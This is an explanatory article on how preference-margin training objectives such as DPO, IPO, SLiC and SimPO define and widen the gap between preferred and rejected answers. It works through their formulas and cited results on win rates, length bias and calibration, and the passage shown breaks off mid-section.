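# Do preference-margin objectives cost language models helpfulness and calibration?

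## What is a preference margin, and how are helpfulness and calibration measured?

A preference margin measures how much more strongly a language model favours one answer to a prompt than another. Margins matter most in direct preference objectives, a family of training methods that show a model pairs of answers and adjust it until it strongly favours the better answer in each pair. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), SLiC and SimPO are similar methods with different formulas. Developers apply these methods after a model has learnt to predict text and imitate good answers, to make its replies more helpful.

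Researchers disagree about how widening the margin affects a model. It may make the answers more useful, but it may also make them longer or leave the model more confident in them than its accuracy warrants. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because the literature uses "margin" and "gap" for at least five quantities: three properties of the model, one property of the training data, and one constant in the training formula.

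### Preference pairs and the probability of an answer

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled preferred (or chosen) and the other rejected. Human raters supplied the labels in the early work, but much later work takes them from language models. UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 pairs used throughout this literature, has labels from language models. The models score the candidate answers, and the higher-scoring answer is labelled preferred (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*). The label does not record how large the difference in scores was.

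A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so researchers use their natural logarithms, which add instead of multiplying. An answer with a log-probability of −40 has a probability of about 4 in a billion billion. This is ordinary, since a twenty-token answer has that log-probability if each token has a probability of about 13.5%. The important quantity is the difference between two answers' log-probabilities. An answer whose log-probability is one unit lower than another's is 2.7 times less likely, and one that is five units lower is about 150 times less likely.

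Long answers tend to have low total log-probabilities whatever their merit, because every token adds a negative number to the sum. Some researchers therefore divide by the number of tokens, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose the preferred answer has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and the rejected answer has 28 tokens and a log-probability of −42. The preferred answer has the higher sum but the lower average, at −2.0 per token against −1.5. DPO uses sums. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used the average instead, arguing that it is closer to the quantity that guides a model when it generates text.

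DPO also uses a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. DPO scores each answer by how much its probability has changed from its probability under the reference model.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

The step from "a rater preferred A to B" to a training formula rests on a model of choice named after Bradley and Terry. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that raters choose the higher-scoring answer more often the further ahead it is:

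P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to choose either. If one scores 1 point higher, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing it, and a lead of 2.5 points raises that to 92%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change these probabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this model in two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to estimate the scores, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. A constant, β, sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known fact that this penalised problem has an exact solution. Write p(y) for the probability of answer y under the trained model and q(y) for its probability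 under the reference model. At the optimum,

p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a sum over all possible answers to the prompt. Nobody can compute Z for a language model. But the equation also runs backwards, and solving it for the score gives

r(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y)) + β log Z

The term with Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it drops out as soon as one subtracts one answer's score from another's, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model requires. What remains is a loss that contains only the two language models:

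loss = −log σ( β log(p(preferred)/q(preferred)) − β log(p(rejected)/q(rejected)) )

The implicit reward of answer y is β log(p(y)/q(y)), and the reward margin is the expression inside σ. Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to σ(−margin). That factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.08 at a margin of 2.5, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly dominate the training. Rafailov and colleagues found the weighting important because the model could degenerate without it.

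β acts as an exchange rate between log-probability and reward. With β = 0.1, a reward margin of 2.5 takes 25 units of relative log-probability; with β = 0.5, it takes five. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out where perfect training would end if the data recorded the true share of raters on each side. When three raters in four favour the preferred answer, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities should change by a factor of 3^(1/β) from its value under the reference model. That factor is 9 for β = 0.5 and about 59,000 for β = 0.1. Even the larger one need not be enough. It amounts to 11 units of log-probability, and if the reference model puts the rejected answer 12 units ahead, a perfectly trained model still considers the rejected answer more likely. A lead of 12 units needs no great fault in the reference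 model: six extra tokens in the preferred answer, at −2 each, would produce it.

### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −42. The trained model gives them −45 and −72.

The preferred answer has moved by −5, so its implicit reward is −0.5. The rejected answer has moved by −30, so its implicit reward is −3.0. The reward margin is −0.5 − (−3.0) = 2.5, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.08, so this pair looks like a success on a training dashboard.

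Yet the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred answer than it was before training. It is also about ten trillion times less likely to write the rejected answer, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If the preferred answer had risen from −40 to −30 and the rejected one had fallen from −42 to −57, the margin would still be 2.5 and the loss 0.08, but the preferred answer would be 22,000 times more likely than at the start. A fall in the preferred answer's probability during preference training is called likelihood displacement. The lost probability may go to better or worse answers outside the pair, and the loss does not determine which.

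### Five quantities under one name

| Quantity | What it is | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | Implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer; depends on the reference model and β | 2.5, up from 0 |
| Likelihood gap | Log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer, under the trained model alone | 27, up from 2 |
| Target margin (γ) | A constant that the developer writes into the loss to demand a wider gap | Absent from DPO |
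| Token margin | Highest next-token score minus the second highest, at one position in a text | The pair does not determine it |
| Rating gap | Quality score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer, in the training data | Fixed before training starts |

The reward margin and the likelihood gap are the most closely related measures. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) writes the DPO loss so that the reward margin is β times the change in the likelihood gap since the reference model. In the example, this is 0.1 × (27 − 2) = 2.5. For any single pair, the two therefore rise and fall together. Across pairs they may not, and they can even have opposite signs. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40, and training lowers only the rejected answer, to −45. With the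 same β, the reward margin is 0.5, while the likelihood gap is still −5.

Models trained with DPO often still assign the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. Chen and colleagues tested openly available models from 2023 and 2024 on pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset and counted how often the preferred answer was more likely. For two DPO-trained models, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, it was more likely in 42% of pairs by summed log-probability and 53 to 54% by average log-probability. Meng and colleagues found about 50% by the average, even on pairs from DPO's own training set. A rising reward margin in a training log is therefore poor evidence that preferred answers have become more likely than rejected ones.

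Researchers choose the target margin and measure the reward margin and likelihood gap. In SimPO, the reward is β times the average log-probability, with no reference model, and the loss is −log σ(reward of preferred − reward of rejected − γ), where γ is the target margin. When the preferred response leads by 1, the loss is 0.69 with γ = 1 but 0.31 without γ, so the target margin makes training push harder to widen the lead. The gap a model reaches can still be above or below γ. Other objectives include their own targets.

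*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the token margin as the difference between the two highest logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. A token margin of 4 makes the first candidate about 55 times as likely as the second. It measures how firmly a model commits to a word in an answer it is writing itself, and doesn't involve a preferred or rejected answer. The paper also uses the word "margin" for the reward margin, which it defines without β, and argues that DPO raises the token margin by raising the reward margin. The shared name doesn't establish that one causes the other. A model can widen the reward margin on a training pair by making the rejected answer much less likely, with little change in how it picks its next word on an unrelated factual question.

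Rating gaps can be measured before any training. Pang and colleagues use them to measure difficulty, treating pairs with a small gap as hard, and find that about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one point. Other researchers score the two answers with a reward model instead of using the original ratings. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, compared that score difference with DPO's implicit reward margin and found that the two led to contradictory choices of training pairs. Earlier work had reported gains from choosing pairs with a large reward-model margin, and also from choosing pairs with a small implicit margin, so the two rules conflict when both margins are large. In one pair, the answer labelled as preferred was 6.2 points ahead by the reward model's scores but 5.5 points behind by the language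 model's implicit reward. The language model's ranking was correct, because the labelled answer was wrong. *Less is More* (2025) likewise reports only a weak correlation between the two measures. Pairs with a high implicit margin had reward-model margins across the whole range, including strongly negative ones, although implicit margins from two models of different sizes agreed well with each other.

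Evidence about one of the five quantities does not necessarily apply to another. An experiment that keeps only pairs with a large rating gap tests the effect of clearer labels. Raising γ changes how long each pair continues to influence training. Neither experiment alone shows how the token margin changes.

### Win rates, accuracy and length

Helpfulness can't be measured directly, so most papers on preference training use a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model. Chen and colleagues call human judgement the gold standard but note that it is expensive and depends on who the raters are, so the judge is usually another language model. AlpacaEval, the most common benchmark in the papers discussed here, has 805 prompts. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4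 Turbo both writes the baseline answers and acts as the judge, returning a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, and a model compared with itself scores 50%.

Judges favor long answers, which distorts the win rate. When Dubois and colleagues compared the baseline model with itself under different instructions, its win rate against its normal answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the prompt's difficulty. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction with the length term set to zero. This correction changed the baseline's two win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers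 were about a third shorter than the baseline's, from 29.0% to 40.4%. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The adjusted figure estimates what would happen at equal length, without comparing answers of equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this is a weakness when a model's answers vary little in length, because the regression then has no short or long examples from which to estimate the effect of length, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. The correction also does not address other judge biases, such as a liking for lists.

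Win rates from different tests are hard to compare. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports a "win probability" calculated by passing a single reward model's scores through σ. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical prompts, has its own baseline. Even the order of methods can change between tests. Starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues measured a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 32.1% for SimPO and 23.8% for CPO, a related objective. On Arena-Hard, CPO was slightly ahead, at 22.6% to 21.0%.

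Task accuracy is the share of questions with a checkable answer, such as arithmetic or general knowledge questions, that the model gets right. It doesn't rely on a judge and is more reliable than measures that do, but it is narrower because it measures little about tone, clarity or whether a reply addressed what the user wanted. Answer length is the average number of tokens or characters, and it needs to be reported alongside any win rate, length-controlled or not.

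### Calibration and the ranking of errors

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this ideal. To compute it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size.

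Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 60 are right. All the answers fall in one group, with a distance of 0.30 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.30. If the model gives another 100 answers at a confidence of 0.6 and 60 are again right, the second group has a distance of zero, and the ECE over all 200 answers falls to 0.15. ECE measures only the size of the error, so a very underconfident model could also have an ECE of 0.30. Comparing average confidence with accuracy shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

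AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidences. A value of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model that gave all 100 answers at 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

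If the answers stay the same but the model gives its 60 correct ones a confidence of 0.99 and its 40 wrong ones 0.85, the AUROC rises to 1, and a user who discards everything below 0.9 discards every error. The ECE worsens from 0.30 to about 0.35, because 0.85 is far too high for answers that are all wrong. If the model instead gives all 100 answers 0.6, the ECE falls to a perfect 0, but the AUROC returns to 0.5, and any threshold that discards one error discards every other answer too.

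Actual training produces the same divergence between ECE and AUROC. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with DPO and tested it on seven benchmarks. Average ECE improved from 0.163 to 0.117, while average AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.785. They attribute the better ECE to a rise in accuracy from 78.2% to 81.3%. When an overconfident model gets more answers right, its accuracy moves closer to its confidence, even if it is no better at recognising its mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047 while AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629, a decline that a paper reporting only ECE would have missed.

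Both measures also depend on how confidence is defined. For open questions, Xie and colleagues ask the model whether its answer is correct and take the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Huang, Li and colleagues take the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer. They also count confident errors, which are wrong answers with a mean of at least 0.95, because these would pass a strict confidence filter. The two methods can give different results for the same model, because a model may give the tokens of a name high probability and still answer "No" when asked whether the name is correct.

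### Three separate questions

A wider preference margin could make answers more useful, make them longer, or make the model more confident than its accuracy justifies. The measures make these effects easy to confuse. Longer answers raise a plain win rate, so a change in length can look like a gain in usefulness. Higher accuracy lowers the ECE of an overconfident model, so a gain in usefulness can look like better judgement about its own errors.

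## How wide a gap does each objective ask for?

DPO, IPO, SLiC and SimPO all widen the gap between the two answers in a preference pair. IPO and SLiC stop at a certain width, but DPO and SimPO have no stopping point for a pair with a single label, so the gap they reach depends on how long and how hard the developer trains.

One number makes the objectives easier to compare. Let d be the growth in the likelihood gap since the reference model, in nats (the units of a natural logarithm). In the worked example above, the gap went from 2 to 27, so d was 25 nats. DPO's reward margin is βd. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO, IPO and a common version of SLiC apply three textbook classification losses to this margin:

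DPO (logistic loss): log(1 + e^(−βd))

IPO (squared loss): (βd − 1)²

SLiC (hinge loss): max(0, 1 − βd)

Each loss falls as the gap d rises from 0, so all three begin by widening it. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a training step changes the gap, and the slopes differ most once the gap is wide.

### DPO: a push that fades but never ends

With β = 0.1, DPO's gradient weight, β·σ(−margin), falls from 0.05 at the start of training to 0.00067 at a margin of 5, but it never reaches zero or changes sign. If a pair has only one label, a wider gap always lowers the loss.

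When labels conflict, the best margin is finite. Suppose ten raters judge the same pair and eight choose answer A. Each of their eight labels pushes A's margin up with a strength proportional to σ(−margin), and each of the other two pushes it down in proportion to σ(margin). At a margin of 0, all ten push equally hard, so the eight outweigh the two. As the margin grows, the upward pushes weaken and the downward pushes strengthen. They balance at a margin of about 1.39, where the eight push with a strength of 0.2 each and the two with 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6 in each direction.

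In general, if a share s of raters prefers A, the best margin is

ln(s / (1 − s))

For s = 0.8, the best margin is ln 4, or 1.39, which is also the lead at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 80% of raters will choose A. This margin requires a gap of 13.9 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.8 nats at β = 0.5. The best margin rises slowly at first and then steeply, reaching 2.2 for 90% agreement, 4.6 for 99%, and infinity for 100%.

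### The case for IPO

DPO has no finite best margin for a pair whose labels are unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that small samples make unanimous labels common. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time. With one label the data are always unanimous, and one time in five that label favours the less popular answer. Datasets such as UltraFeedback have a single label per pair, so DPO has no finite best margin on any of their pairs taken alone.

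β is supposed to keep the trained model close to the reference model, but it can't do so at an infinite margin. A larger β reduces the number of nats needed for any finite margin, while an infinite margin still takes infinitely many. The fully trained model gives the rejected answer a probability of zero whatever the value of β.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to DPO's objective, which they showed in effect maximises the log-odds of winning a comparison when the Bradley–Terry model holds. On that scale, raising the win probability from 99% to 99.75% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 80%, and there is no upper limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same weakness in principle. In practice, they argued, its separate reward model never fits the labels perfectly, so its scores stay finite and the penalty for drifting from the reference model remains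 effective. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. It maximises the chance that the model's answer beats one drawn from the source of the training answers, minus τ times the drift from the reference model. (τ has the same role here as β in reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose there are only two possible answers, everyone prefers A to B, and both the reference model and the data source produce each half the time. Against an answer drawn from the data source, A wins 75% of the time and B wins 25%, counting an answer matched against itself as half a win. The optimal d is the difference between these chances divided by τ, or 0.5/τ. The trained model therefore picks A 51% of the time with τ = 10, 62% with τ = 1, and 99% with τ = 0.1. The optimum for DPO is 100% in all three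 cases.

The training loss on a preference pair has the same target:

loss = (d − 1/(2τ))²

The factor of 2 appears because the derivation uses each label in both directions. Read forwards, the label gives a target of 1/τ; read backwards, it gives a target of 0. The best compromise under a squared loss is halfway between the two. (Tang and colleagues' version of the loss has its target at 1/β, so their β corresponds to 2τ.)

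IPO's push on d starts at 1/τ, falls linearly to zero at the target, and then reverses. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, which changes the ratio of probabilities by a factor of about 150. In the worked example d was 25, so IPO would reduce it by 20 nats. Disagreement among the labels lowers the target in proportion. If 80% of the labels favour A, the best d is 60% of the unanimous target, or 3 nats.

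As with DPO, a pair can reach IPO's optimum and still be in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues showed that the likelihood gap at this optimum is the reference model's gap plus 1/(2τ). For the earlier pair whose likelihood gap rose from −10 to −5, IPO's loss would be zero at τ = 0.1. The optimum orders every pair correctly only if 1/(2τ) exceeds the largest lead the reference model gives to any rejected answer.

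IPO doesn't rule out likelihood displacement either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio of the two answers' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability near its value under the reference model.

The experiments in the IPO paper support the mathematics but involve no language model. One experiment used three possible answers, a uniform reference model and one label for each pair (A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C). Each answer had its own adjustable score, and training ran for 18,000 steps, long enough to converge. DPO put all the probability on A at every regularisation strength τ tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as τ rose.

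Neither condition holds for a large language model, whose weights have to fit thousands of pairs at once. Similar pairs with opposing labels restrain each other much as repeated labels on one pair do. Similarly, Tang and colleagues expected the logistic loss to behave reasonably well in practice because real preferences are almost never unanimous. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) makes the bolder claim that IPO's bounded preferences resolve DPO's over-optimisation. The bound is a property of the formula and doesn't guarantee better answers. When Tang and colleagues trained models with each loss, quality rose and then fell with the squared loss as well as the logistic loss.

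### SLiC: a threshold

SLiC is short for sequence likelihood calibration. "Calibration" here means giving better answers higher probability, which is different from matching confidence to accuracy. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied it to human preferences with the loss

loss = max(0, δ − log p(preferred) + log p(rejected)) − λ log p(target text)

The first term is zero when the likelihood gap is at least δ. Below that threshold, it pushes equally hard to widen the gap whether a pair is 0.1 or 10 nats short. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards the model for reproducing a known good text, which keeps the model near its starting point without a reference model in memory.

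Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, which requires the preferred answer to be only 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. Because this threshold applies to the likelihood gap itself, SLiC's effect on a pair can differ greatly from that of DPO or IPO. In the worked example, the gap was already 2 under the reference model, so SLiC's first term would be zero from the start, while DPO would begin pushing at half its maximum strength. For the pair that began at −10, SLiC would keep pushing until the gap had grown by 11 nats, making the preferred answer the more likely one.

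Later versions keep the same name but use much wider gaps. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) rewrote the threshold as the inverse of a scaling constant and set that constant to 0.05, which makes the threshold 20 nats instead of 1. They also dropped the second term after finding it made no significant difference, and added a variant that measures the gap relative to a reference model. *Generalized Preference Optimization* uses this variant, and so does the widely used training library TRL, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). With a threshold of 1 on the reward margin and β = 0.1, the objective stops widening the gap when d reaches 10 nats.

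Liu and colleagues described DPO as a logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with clear space on either side. This comparison explains why the gap SLiC trains towards doesn't depend on how strongly raters agreed. When a majority of the labels on a pair favour A, the hinge loss is lowest exactly at the threshold, whether the majority is 55% or 95%. DPO's best margin would be 0.2 in the first case and 2.9 in the second.

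The gap for a pair above the threshold can still grow or shrink, because updates for other pairs change the same weights. The threshold also doesn't limit changes outside the training pairs. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human-labelled pairs of answers written by other models, the loss fell as expected, but the model's answers kept getting longer. Training converged when the model itself had written the pairs.

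### SimPO: a shifted curve

If a is the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's, SimPO's reward margin is βa and its loss is

loss = −log σ(βa − γ)

Meng and colleagues introduced γ to ensure that the preferred answer's reward exceeds the rejected answer's by at least γ, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The push on a is β·σ(γ − βa), which is the DPO curve shifted right by γ. When the reward gap βa equals γ, the push is β·σ(0), half its maximum, so training continues to widen the gap.

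With γ = 1, a pair at a margin of 1 gets 50% of the maximum push, compared with 27% if γ were 0. At a margin of 3, the figures are 12% and 5%. A larger γ thus keeps a stronger push on correctly ordered pairs as their margins grow. For a pair with one label, the best margin is infinite at any value of γ. If 80% of labels favour one answer, the best margin is finite but doesn't equal γ. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the best margin from 1.39 to 2.15.

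This makes SimPO's target margin a different kind of target from IPO's, although Meng and colleagues describe the two as similar. IPO's loss widens the gap when it is below the target, narrows it when it is above, and has no effect at the target itself. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of γ, treating it as the strength of a constraint, which has to match the gaps already in the data. The paper reports that win rates were far more sensitive to γ on pairs with small gaps.

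Averaging also changes the scale of the gap. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the margin equals γ when the preferred answer leads by 0.5 nats per token. That is a total lead of 10 nats if both answers are 20 tokens long, and 100 nats if both are 200 tokens long. In DPO with β = 0.1, a d of 100 nats would give a margin of 10, where the gradient's weight is almost zero. In SimPO, the weight could still be half its maximum at the same total gap. A β of 2 in SimPO therefore doesn't imply a tighter constraint on the model than a β of 0.1 in DPO.

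### What β does

In both DPO and SimPO, β multiplies the push and also determines how soon it fades as the preferred answer's lead grows. Fan and colleagues calculated the push for SimPO, ignoring γ. When the preferred answer leads by 0.5 nats per token, the push is 0.54 for β = 2, 0.38 for β = 5 and 0.07 for β = 10. When the rejected answer leads by that much, the push is 1.5, 4.6 and 9.9, respectively. With a high β, training therefore concentrates on pairs in the wrong order and has little effect on correctly ordered pairs that are already well separated, so the best β depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains.

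Fan and colleagues' own objective, ξ-DPO, replaces both constants with a finite target, ξ. It divides the lead in average log-probability by the size of the two averages' sum, which gives a value between −1 and 1. It then penalises the squared distance between that value and ξ. Past the target, a correction factor weakens the pull back towards it. The developer chooses ξ from the distribution of gaps before training. For datasets labelled by a strong reward model, they suggest a value between the 90th and 95th percentiles.

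The same value of β also has different effects in different losses. Tang and colleagues showed that every smooth loss in their family behaves approximately like the squared loss while the model is still close to the reference model. By their formula, DPO at a given β initially resembles a squared loss with half that β. At β = 0.1, DPO therefore starts out as if its target were a gap of 20 nats, while the squared loss has a target of 10. Comparing two objectives at equal β therefore partly compares two gap widths.

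### The gap that training reaches

No real training run reaches an infinite margin, and a simple calculation shows where a run is likely to stop. Suppose DPO trains on a single pair, and each step changes the margin by an amount proportional to σ(−margin). The time needed to reach a margin m is proportional to m + e^m − 1, which is about 14 units for a margin of 2.5, about 150 for a margin of 5 and about 22,000 for a margin of 10. Once the margin is large in this model, doubling either the number of epochs (passes through the data) or the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) adds only about 0.7 to it, or 7 nats at β = 0.1.

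β can move the two measures of the gap in opposite directions. Suppose the single-pair run lasts long enough to reach a margin of 5 with β = 0.5, which is a d of 10 nats. The same number of steps with β = 0.1 reaches a margin of only 1.7, but this takes 17 nats. The run with the smaller reward margin has changed the model's relative probabilities more. Training logs usually show the reward margin, so a comparison between runs with different β can give the wrong order. Real runs are less tidy, because pairs interact and common optimisers rescale each step.

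Tang and colleagues measured how far models drifted from the reference model during training. They trained on a summarisation dataset for 20,000 steps with each loss, using values of β from 0.01 to 100 and two learning rates, and tested the model every 2,000 steps. With DPO, models trained at β = 0.01 easily moved far from the reference model, while those trained at β = 100 stayed close to it. The results for neighbouring values of β formed an almost continuous range, so developers could get much the same drift from different combinations of β and training time. At high β, the squared loss limited drift the most, followed by the hinge loss and then the logistic loss. At low β, the choice of loss made little difference.

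The effect is probably weak at low β because the losses restrain the gap on answers in the dataset, whereas drift depends on the answers that the trained model now writes. Tang and colleagues found that the two moved together near the reference model but diverged further away from it. IPO's finite target therefore limits the gap in the training pairs, and only indirectly limits how much the model changes.

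SimPO's objective doesn't measure the model's distance from a reference model. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied training data to limit drift. They found that drift on preferred answers stayed reasonably small and shrank as β rose, though less sharply than in DPO. They acknowledge that without an explicit restraint, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate.

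Early stopping can also limit the gap, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention it as a standard remedy for DPO's overfitting. Researchers often use it without describing it as a limit on the margin. Liu and colleagues kept the saved version of each model that a separate ranking model scored highest, and Zhao and colleagues did the same for SLiC on human-labelled pairs. A published result for "DPO" or "SLiC" therefore depends on the stopping rule as well as the loss.

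The table compares the objectives on a pair with a single label.

| Objective | Finite target | Reference model | Length normalisation | Behaviour past the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Yes | No | No target to pass; the push fades but never reaches zero |
| IPO | Growth of 1/(2τ) nats in the likelihood gap | Yes | No | The push reverses and strengthens with the overshoot |
| SLiC, original form | Likelihood gap of at least δ nats | No | No | The pair exerts no push; the separate imitation term continues |
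| SLiC, reference-model form | Growth of at least 1/β nats in the likelihood gap | Yes | No | The pair exerts no push |
| SimPO | None; γ only shifts the curve | No | Yes | Half the maximum push at a margin of γ, fading beyond it |
| ξ-DPO | Relative lead of ξ, between −1 and 1 | No | Yes | A weak pull back towards ξ |

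## Does a wider gap make answers better?

Widening the gap usually improves a model's answers at first and then makes them worse. The decline can begin before the first pass through the dataset ends, and the training loss may keep falling during it. Almost all the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, even in papers published in 2026, so the results are a better guide to how the objectives behave than to the best settings for a current model.

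### Raising the target margin

SimPO offers a fairly clean test because researchers can raise its target margin γ without changing the rest of the loss. When Meng and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B, ranking accuracy (the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward) kept rising with γ, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

These results are compatible because ranking accuracy concerns two existing answers, while the win rate concerns answers the model writes itself. A model can get better at ranking answers while getting worse at writing them. Meng and colleagues found that a higher γ spread the reward margins over a wider range and lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They suggested that a large γ improves the ranking but makes the probabilities less well calibrated, and they left the idea for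 later work.

They also compared the tuned value of γ with no target margin in two set-ups. Mistral-Base is a pretrained model that they first trained to chat. Mistral-Instruct is a finished chat model that they trained on pairs of its own answers.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | SimPO, γ = 0 | SimPO, tuned γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 15.1% | 16.8% | 21.5% |
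| Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 11.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 26.8% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 16.3% | 20.5% | 21.0% |

The target margin accounts for 4.7 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral-Base, but only 1.2 of 5.3 points with Mistral-Instruct. A win rate near 30% on 805 prompts has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. Meng and colleagues also chose the margin from several values, which gives the tuned value an advantage.

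Fan and colleagues tested larger values of γ on Pythia-2.8B, a small model from 2023. They trained it separately on pairs of answers that were close in reward and on pairs that were far apart, then used GPT-4 to judge the results.

| Training pairs | β | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close in reward | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Far apart in reward | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

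Setting the target margin γ to 6 ruined the model when it trained on close pairs, but γ made almost no difference with distant pairs. Fan and colleagues attribute this to close answers sharing most of their wording and so needing little additional separation.

However, the two rows also differ in β, which changes the lead that a given γ sets as the target. SimPO's push falls to half its maximum when the preferred answer leads by γ/β nats per token. That lead is 3, 1.5 or 0.5 nats in the first row (close pairs) and 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1 in the second (distant pairs), so the widest target for distant pairs is only slightly wider than the narrowest for close pairs. The table therefore doesn't show that a wide target is safe for distant pairs.

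A lead of 3 nats per token is also extreme. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so even if the model were certain of every token in the preferred answer, it would have to give the tokens of the rejected answer a typical probability below 5%. Language models rarely assign ordinary fluent text such low probabilities. Training can reach this target only by making normal wording improbable, and until then the pressure to widen the gap stays near full strength.

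For DPO, Fan and colleagues cite results from the paper on β-DPO, a variant that adjusts β to the data. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.5, the win rate on close pairs fell from 43% to 37% and then 33%, while the win rate on distant pairs rose from 7% to 28% and then 31%. A smaller β lets the likelihood gap grow further, so a wide gap seems to help with close pairs and hurt with distant ones.

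This is hard to reconcile with the γ results, where widening the gap on close pairs did harm. One possible reason is that the highest γ required a far wider gap than any of the β values. Another is that β also determines how much weight training gives to pairs in the right order relative to pairs in the wrong order. Neither sweep changes only the width of the gap.

### Following the gap during training

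Shi and colleagues measured the gap while training two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used three losses, DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's, and tried six settings of each loss's main constant. In DPO and IPO, this constant controls the scale of the gap. For the hinge loss, they kept the threshold at 1 and varied the weight of a term that supports the preferred answer's probability.

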